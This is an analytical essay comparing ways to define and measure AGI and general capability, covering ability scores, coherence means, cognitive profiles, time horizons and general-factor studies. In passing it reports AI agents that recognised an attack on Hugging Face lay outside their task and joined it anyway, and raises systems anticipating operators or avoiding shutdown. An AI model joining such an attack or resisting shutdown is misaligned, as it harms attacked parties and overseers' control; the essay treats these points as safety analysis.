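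The grid also doesn't reliably show how dangerous a system is. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from narrow systems, and from general ones below the Expert level, to come mostly from what people do, and they associate the most extreme risks with general systems at levels 4 and 5. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, which doesn't fit this account well unless OpenAI's models had already reached the Expert level. Morris and colleagues do warn that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter, because it might, for example, become very good at chemical engineering before it reasons well about ethics. But one new skill, however dangerous, would rarely change a rating based on most tasks.

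### A separate scale for autonomy

Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately. Their scale runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At levels 1 to 4, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, in that order. A grammar checker is a tool, while a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. An expert AI leads the work, and a person gives guidance or does parts of it.

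Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a company could own an AGI and use it only for advice. The table of risks lists misalignment at level 5, where the system acts without a person directing it.

Some of the examples are debatable. Morris and colleagues use protein folding to illustrate level 4, but AlphaFold predicts a structure when a scientist submits a sequence, which looks more like a consultant's role. This matters for safety because a level 4 rating would suggest that AlphaFold directs research, when the scientist decides what to ask and how to use the answer.

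### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of tasks that *Levels of AGI* had left open two years earlier. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says it replaced a vague "wide range" of tasks with ten key capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult. They take their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognition, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on how people's test scores vary together.

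Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
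| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
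| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition describes tasks and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and publish a score, but two graders may score the same system differently.

These figures are from October 2025. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no score for a later model has been found. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists six record-setting models released between November 2025 and June 2026. The 57% therefore describes a model from August 2025 and is not an estimate of how close the best systems are now. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but checking that prediction would require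 scoring newer models.

GPT-5 lost 43 points, 16 of them on tasks involving images or sound. These 16 include every point it lost for working memory. A well-educated blind adult could lose most of the 10 points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Many graduates would also fall short of 100, because that score requires mastery of all the tested abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and say that other choices of tasks and weights could be reasonable.

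Weighting every broad ability equally suits alignment researchers poorly. Planning is worth only 1 point, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, is worth 2. A system that acquired both would gain much of what it needs to anticipate its operators, but its total would rise by only 3 points. GPT-5 already had full marks for both.

### When one ability scores zero

Averaging a system's scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 50% on each of two abilities, and another scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. Both average 50%, although the second system lacks one of the abilities.

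A power mean can tell them apart. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, one takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares that average. The even system still gets 50%, while the uneven one gets ((10 + 0)/2)² = 25%. As p falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all n scores multiplied together. The uneven system then gets 0%, because one of its scores is zero.

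GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their square roots average about 7.005, and squaring that gives about 49.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 57% |
| Power mean (p = 0.5) | about 15% | about 49% |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's ordinary average was more than double GPT-4's, but both models had a geometric mean of zero because they scored zero for storing long-term memories. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for that ability, its average would have risen only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 54%.

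The geometric mean also depends heavily on how the list divides abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities, on which GPT-5 scores 0% and 40%. The 0% makes the geometric mean of all its scores zero. If the two abilities were counted as one and their scores averaged, GPT-5 would get 20% for memory, and the geometric mean of the nine resulting scores would be about 54%.

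Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide a crucial failure. A system could score 90% overall and still have what they call "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores. A geometric mean would exaggerate the failure, because a zero on one ability makes the overall score zero. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to store new memories but still reason and converse well, and a geometric mean would give that person the same score as an object with no abilities.

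### A measure of coherence

No single exponent is obviously right, so Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages over a range of them. The measure is

½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

At the upper end, strengths can fully offset weaknesses. At the lower end, M(p) is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does. GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, not 57%, which makes little difference.)

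The argument for such a measure is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to store what is learned, so the weakest part can limit the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues agree and compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component.

But the exact figures depend on a technical choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. Using a number a thousand times smaller would halve this to 8%, since the tenth root of 1/1,000 is about 1/2, even though GPT-5's abilities would be the same. Measuring GPT-5's memory can't settle which number to use.

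Fourati also notes that the coherence scores are close to results on difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% and 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the video-game test. Those results are closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on another test, compared with 7% for coherence. These matches are weak support for the coherence scores, because the two kinds of percentage measure different things and an easier set of puzzles would have removed the match.

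In a second trial, Fourati applied the measure to 17 benchmarks that Google had used to compare four models. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67%, while its ordinary average was about 72%. None of the 17 benchmarks tests long-term memory, and Gemini didn't score zero on any of them, so the result doesn't show that Gemini was nearly three times as coherent as GPT-5. Fourati accepts that such a score describes only the abilities tested.

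The trial also shows that a low score can reflect a hard test rather than a missing ability. GPT-5.1 scored 1% on a set of very difficult mathematics competition problems but 94% on another competition. Most educated adults would probably do badly on the difficult set too, and the coherence measure would treat this as a serious gap in their abilities.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) offers a stricter method. It scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result in that family, and requires the system to pass a threshold in every family to reach a given level. Treating the ten abilities as families and their subtests as the tests within them gives GPT-5 100% for reading and writing, 100% for mathematics, 50% for general knowledge, and zero for the other seven. This method is useful for finding gaps, but it ignores what the model does well.

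An employer who wants one system to do a whole job has reason to penalise unevenness, since a missing ability may make the system useless. For safety, the highest scores can matter more than the lowest. A system that was superhuman at hacking but couldn't judge music would meet Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability, even though its coherence score could be close to zero.

### DeepMind's cognitive profile

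The protocol that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 divides cognition into ten faculties and has no overall score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several faculties together.

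Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They should use several formats, have outsiders check both the tasks and the results, and keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

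Burnell and colleagues interpret a percentile below 50 in any faculty as a significant weakness, likely to cause trouble in some real situations. They write that a system above the 50th percentile in all ten has matched at least half of the sample, but this understates how few people would do as well. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in every one, since (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. People who do well in one faculty often do well in others, so the real proportion is higher, but still well under half.

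The protocol is so far only a plan. The paper's three profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Social cognition is especially relevant to alignment because a system needs it to predict what its operators will notice. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers must separately test a system's propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks.

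Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. A chatbot might look up a fact it can't remember, or keep weeks of notes in its context because it has no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they give a false impression of generality. Burnell and colleagues would allow built-in tools, but admit that a test of memory for historical events then becomes a test of searching the Internet. It seems better to count the workaround when predicting what a system could do to the world, but the missing ability is more informative for predicting where the system will break down, such as in a task that needs months of accumulated experience.

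### Which people to compare with

The same performance can also get very different ratings depending on which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

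Suppose 50 people in a sample of 1,000 can program, and a system programs better than 25 of them. Compared with these skilled adults, the system is at the 50th percentile and only just Competent. But it also beats the 950 people who can't program, so it is ahead of 975 people in the whole sample and above the 97th percentile.

Both comparisons are valid. The comparison with skilled adults is more useful to someone deciding whether to replace a programmer. The comparison with the whole sample shows how much the system adds to what an ordinary person could do, which matters to someone worried that it will help amateurs cause harm. But comparing with the whole sample makes specialised skills look more impressive than common ones, because most people in the sample never learned the specialised ones. A profile that included both programming and reading would therefore exaggerate the difference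 between the system's abilities in the two.

### Generality graded by time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes comparing systems with experts who have limited time. He calls a system a t-AGI if it does better at most cognitive tasks than most experts could with a time limit of t. He prefers experts because most people have so little experience of coding or chess that "better than most humans" has no clear meaning there. He also gives examples of what a system would have to do at each time limit.

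| Time t | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, blur an image |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, learn the rules of a game |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, develop an app, review a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Found a start-up, become proficient in a new field, make a scientific discovery |
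| 1 year | Almost everything |

The time limit applies only to the humans, and the AI may take as long as it needs. Ngo extends the idea to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and he usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. He chose time as the scale because he thinks staying coherent over long periods is very difficult, even for people. Training a system on long tasks also takes more computing power and real time, so developers can collect less data about those tasks.

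In 2023, Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. These were impressions, since he had no set of tasks to test the systems on. METR has since turned a similar idea into a measurement called the time horizon.

One commenter objected that experts start preparing long before a timed test begins. Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, could answer questions in one second that were far beyond any AI of the time, because he had spent years developing intuitions about the subject. A chess grandmaster with one second per move could likewise easily beat GPT-4. Ngo replied that it is unfair to choose questions that suit one expert's past work. Spending a month on original research into a laser sensor is a task for a 1-month AGI, and answering questions about that research afterwards is not a separate one-second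 task. This is reasonable, but it makes t depend on where the tester decides a task begins.

The commenter also doubted that tasks that take people the same amount of time are equally hard for machines. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month and be fairly easy for an AI, while a month of original research might be beyond language models. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become capable of all one-month tasks at once, though he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think. He also thought AI would be able to write a passable summary much sooner than one as good as an expert could write in a month.

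The grade doesn't include strategic awareness, so a researcher who wanted to know whether a 1-hour AGI had a reason to avoid shutdown would have to test for that awareness separately. Ngo made a prediction about something close to strategic awareness, giving more than a 50% chance that by the end of 2025 neural networks would understand what they are and how their actions affect the world as well as humans understand their own situation.

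### Abilities that people don't have

All these schemes start from human abilities, so they can leave out abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of generating images directly and perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They expect AI systems to develop other abilities that don't fit their ten faculties. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, so they expect it could have a wider range of abilities than any human, as well as perform better.

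None of the ten abilities or ten faculties measures how well a system works with copies of itself. This omission matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably achieved more together than any one of them could have alone. Ngo's framework allows for groups of people, but he deliberately sets aside how many copies of the AI are running.

A scale based on human abilities can also hide improvement at the top. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so a later model that surpassed every living mathematician would receive the same score.

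Burnell and colleagues reply that their list is a starting point that they will need to add to. In any case, its purpose is to show whether a system can match people, and a machine's extra senses don't affect that. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with dangerous abilities separately. They define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, and say that either might arrive before or after AGI. Treating these separately is sensible, as long as nobody takes a low AGI score as evidence that such systems are far away.

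### Whether a list of skills amounts to general intelligence

A more basic objection is that a system could have every skill on a list and still be unable to learn anything else. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, storing new memories is worth 10 of the 100 points and adapting to unstated rules through feedback is worth 1, so a system that could do neither might still score 89%.

Each group has a partial reply. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, so a system that can't store what it learns doesn't qualify, however high its total. Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a separate faculty, so a weakness in it would show in the system's profile. They also include problem solving and social cognition because a system might have all the basic faculties but fail to combine them. Morris and colleagues go further and call for a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding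 tasks to. Developers can't prepare for a task that nobody has thought of yet, so a system that keeps passing would show that it has more than a stock of skills.

How much a test shows about the range of a system's abilities depends on how new its tasks are. Private questions about familiar kinds of problem test only what Chollet calls local generalisation. To test broader generalisation, testers would have to add kinds of task that neither the system nor its developers had seen.

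Longer times on Ngo's scale require more learning. A 1-hour AGI must learn the rules of a new game, a 1-day AGI must become good at new games, and a 1-month AGI must become proficient in a new field. But another commenter pointed out that people take more than a year to become surgeons or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. An AI might do every job that exists today, because its training data covers them all, and still be unable to learn a profession that appears later. Ngo expects people can almost always divide projects longer than a year into smaller tasks. That is plausible for constructing a mathematical proof but much less so for learning a profession, where each year's work depends on what the learner has retained from earlier years.

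## Checking whether abilities rise together

If abilities rise together, testers can predict some of a model's scores from others. A developer who sees a new model improve at mathematics and coding should then expect it to have improved at things nobody tested, perhaps including its ability to model its operators. If abilities don't rise together, testers need a separate test for each one.

### Correlation and the general factor

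A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other. It is 1 when they fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Among his students, marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67.

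English marks had a correlation of 0.67 with French marks. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in French marks that English marks account for, so that share is 0.67², or about 45%. (Arbital's page on general intelligence mistakenly gives 67%.) Spearman also combined all the tests into one central score. Its correlation with French was 0.88, so it accounted for 0.88², or about 77%, of the variation in French marks.

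He explained this by a single quantity, g, that affects every test. In the simplest version of the theory, each mark combines g with something specific to the subject, and the correlation between two subjects is the product of their correlations with g. French has a correlation of 0.88 with g and 0.67 with English, so the correlation between English and g should be 0.67/0.88, or about 0.76. Psychologists call a quantity like g a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

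Principal component analysis is a common way to check whether abilities rise together. The researcher rescales each test's scores to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). This sum is the first component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

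For two tests with a correlation of r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. For French and English, these are 1.67 and 0.33, so the first component accounts for 1.67/2, or about 84%, of the variation. Even two unrelated tests would give 50%, so 84% is less impressive than it sounds. Five unrelated tests would give 20%, though chance can raise that a lot when there are few test-takers. Factor analysis is a closely related method for explaining only the variation that the tests share.

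### One factor across 591 models

Researchers have applied these methods to AI by treating language models as the students and benchmarks as the school subjects. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591 reasonably distinct ones and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

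Among the language models tested, every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. The general factor is stronger in language models than in people by these figures.

Part of the difference comes from test length. One test had more than 10,000 questions, too many for a person to sit through. A long test contains less random error, and random error weakens correlations. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests, so length can't be the whole explanation.

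The similarity of the tests is a bigger problem. Nine of the 12 came from one collection of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. A more varied set would probably have produced a weaker factor.

The evidence for a general factor is stronger than the evidence for the narrower factors beneath it. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors, but that statistical model gave impossible results, including negative variances. After exploring the data, they settled on the general factor plus a single narrower factor covering both knowledge and reading. They didn't call the general factor intelligence, because the language models might have accumulated expertise without being good at solving new problems. The general factor correlated at 0.54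 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, so size is a plausible common cause but not the only one.

Studies of other samples have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier study of 29 models, found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation in that study was only 0.56. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. The paper interprets this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

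### The rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether the factor has changed over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks that test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

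The first component carried 90% of the variation. The five eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and from these one can calculate how many dimensions the scores effectively have. The formula divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares:

(4.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03)² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.30 / 20.39 ≈ 1.24

Five unrelated benchmarks would have five eigenvalues of 1, and the formula would give 5²/5 = 5. If all five were perfectly correlated, it would give 1. A result of 1.24 means the benchmarks behaved almost like a single test.

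Krakauer then divided the models into four periods. He dropped the science benchmark for this analysis, which left 22 models with complete scores.

| Period | Models | Share of first component | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
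| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that developers no longer shared one approach, and that abilities which used to improve together had begun to improve separately.

The printed eigenvalues can't all be right, because the eigenvalues of four tests must add up to 4. In the last period, the first is 64% of 4, or 2.56, and the second is printed as 1.88, so those two alone add up to 4.44. The figures make sense if Krakauer multiplied the second eigenvalues, but not the first, by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. Dividing the second eigenvalues by that factor gives the last column of the table, which matches, to within rounding, the values he prints elsewhere for the two middle periods.

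The slip affects two of his claims. He writes that the first eigenvalue was 15 times the second in the second period but only 1.8 times in the last. These ratios are probably right, because they match the corrected figures, whereas the printed table would give about 13 and 1.4. He also reports that the second eigenvalue exceeds 1 in both the first and last periods, but after the correction it does so only in the last. An eigenvalue above 1 is a common rule of thumb for recognising a second factor.

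The small number of models is a more serious weakness. Krakauer checked some of his results by shuffling the scores at random. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with only four models. The 64% therefore can't show whether the general factor had weakened, vanished or stayed the same. Krakauer calls the second factor suggestive and says it needs more data.

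His better evidence comes from the two middle periods, each with seven models scored on all five benchmarks. Between those periods, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Seven models is a small sample, and part of the fall could come from benchmarks becoming too easy. When most models score near the maximum on a test, its scores hardly vary, and its correlations with other tests can fall even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

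### Later models are better at everything

Comparing models from different years also makes the general factor look stronger. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost anything, so even two unrelated skills will correlate highly if developers have improved both. Human test scores are much less affected, because psychologists usually test people who live at the same time.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. The line accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. The first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% before. All the correlations were still positive, so models that were good for their time at one thing tended to be good for their time at the others. This is the strongest result in the study,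 although progress hasn't followed a straight line and 19 models is a small sample.

His claim that, apart from the general factor, models gain in one ability at the expense of another is much weaker. He bases it on the correlations between benchmarks after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24.

But the calculation almost guarantees this result. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores after removing it must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative remainders on others. With five benchmarks of equal weight and equal remaining variation, the average correlation must be −1/4, so the observed −0.24 is not evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate science and arithmetic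 with coding, are more informative.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise those differences fairly well. Epoch AI tries to provide that number with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, including some that are too easy for current models and some that were too hard for old ones. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index value into an expected score. Two models that never took the same test can therefore be placed on the same scale, as long as results from other models link the tests.

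The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. A rise from 150 to 160 need not be as large a practical improvement as a rise from 130 to 140.

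Epoch AI argues for a single scale because benchmarks largely rank models in the same order. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference suggests that shared subject matter doesn't explain most of the correlation. However, Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks with results spread over many years, for the same reason that affects Krakauer's data.

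Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) looked at what variation remains after the general dimension is accounted for. In a set of benchmarks created since 2023, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably because Epoch used many more benchmarks of more varied kinds. The second component was only borderline significant. Models with high values on it were good at tasks that involve acting on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

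A single index value can hide differences between models. Two models from 2024, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the November version of GPT-4o, are about equally capable by this measure, with values of 130.0 and 129.4, but they are at opposite ends of the second component.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. One could test whether the general dimension predicts scores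 on an unusual task that developers never trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

The question matters for safety. In a deep world, training a model to write better code could also make it better at anticipating its operators, even if nobody wanted that, whereas in a contingent world its developers would have to train it on something closer to that skill.

### Rising at the same rate from different levels

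Abilities can rise together and still be at very different levels. METR's measurements show this more clearly than percentage scores do, because they compare different kinds of work by how long the tasks take people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, records their times, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. On METR's average curve, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would have about a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task. As in Ngo's scheme, these are human times, and models usually finish much faster.

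METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

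Suppose models now have a horizon of 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use, and both horizons double every four months. Across successive models, the logarithms of the two horizons would have a correlation of exactly 1, and a single component would explain all the variation. But the software horizon would always be 50 times as long, a gap of between five and six doublings, so computer use would stay nearly two years behind. A strong general factor therefore doesn't rule out what researchers call a jagged profile, meaning performance that is very uneven compared with a human's.

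METR describes many weaknesses in the comparison. Several benchmarks had no data on how long the tasks take humans, so METR estimated the times. For computer use, the gap may partly reflect poor tools, since the makers of one benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. On questions about videos, the length of the video hardly affected success, so METR gave no horizon. No benchmark in the set represents nursing or management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. The figures are from early 2025, and the gaps may have changed since.

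In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its main chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives only a lower limit. The result is strong evidence of depth in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which make up most of those tasks, but weak evidence of breadth. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a 16-hour horizon in programming and one of a few minutes elsewhere.

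Even in programming, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do every task that takes a person 16 hours. The test tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while most real work involves other people and knowledge of what happened before. METR compares the horizon with what a new employee or outside contractor could do, not with what somebody who already knows the project could do.

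### Predicting success from what a task demands

A general factor also depends on which models and benchmarks the researcher includes. The *ADELE technical blog* gives this as the main reason some studies find one factor and others find two or three. The blog comes from a project that measures abilities without comparing models with one another.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover features that make any question harder, such as its length. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. After checking that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, the researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

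A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half of the questions right, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model would probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. An overall score would wrongly predict success, because the model's average ability of 2.25 is well above the average demand of 1.25.

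Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason step by step improved their logic, their ability to pick out relevant information and, surprisingly, their modelling of other minds. This suggests that developers can raise some groups of abilities more than others, even though stronger models usually score higher on most scales.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict, from the demands of a question, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They scored the program on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. On familiar tasks, the program gave the first question the higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% on tasks that it hadn't seen in training and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Another program, which used the text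 of the questions instead, did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the scales capture real aspects of difficulty. It is less direct evidence for the ability profiles, because the program learned from each model's past results instead of only comparing a profile with a list of demands. Predictions on new benchmarks also lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, which are the models in the study most like current ones. The best of the 15 models tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

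For alignment, the largest gap is that too few questions involved modelling other minds or acting in a changing situation. Only about 300 involved modelling other minds, so the surprising result about that ability is tentative. A developer who wanted to predict whether a model could anticipate its operators would have to write many more of these.

### Measuring the breadth of a single system

A general factor describes how systems in a group differ from one another, not how broad any one of them is. Suppose three systems take the same three tests. The first scores 10, 50 and 90, the second 12, 52 and 92, and the third 14, 54 and 94. Every pair of tests has a correlation of 1 and one component accounts for all the variation, but each system is very uneven. If all three instead scored 80 on every test, each would be broad and even, but there would be no general factor because the systems would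 not differ.

Abilities can also rise together among specialized systems. In a group of chess programs, skill in the opening would probably correlate strongly with skill in the endgame, and the group would have a strong general factor for chess, even though none of the programs could do anything else.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines generality for one system at a time. Under this definition, a system is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low. An assistant that can do a wide range of simple tasks but no hard ones would qualify.

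They start with a curve ψ(h), the system's average performance on tasks of difficulty h, from 0 to 1. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, from h = 0 to infinity

Generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread, so it is highest when the curve falls in one sharp step. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond, while another solves half of the tasks at every level up to 8. Both have a capability of 4, since 4 × 1 = 8 × 0.5. The first has the greatest possible generality, while the second has much less because it fails many easy tasks and solves some hard ones.

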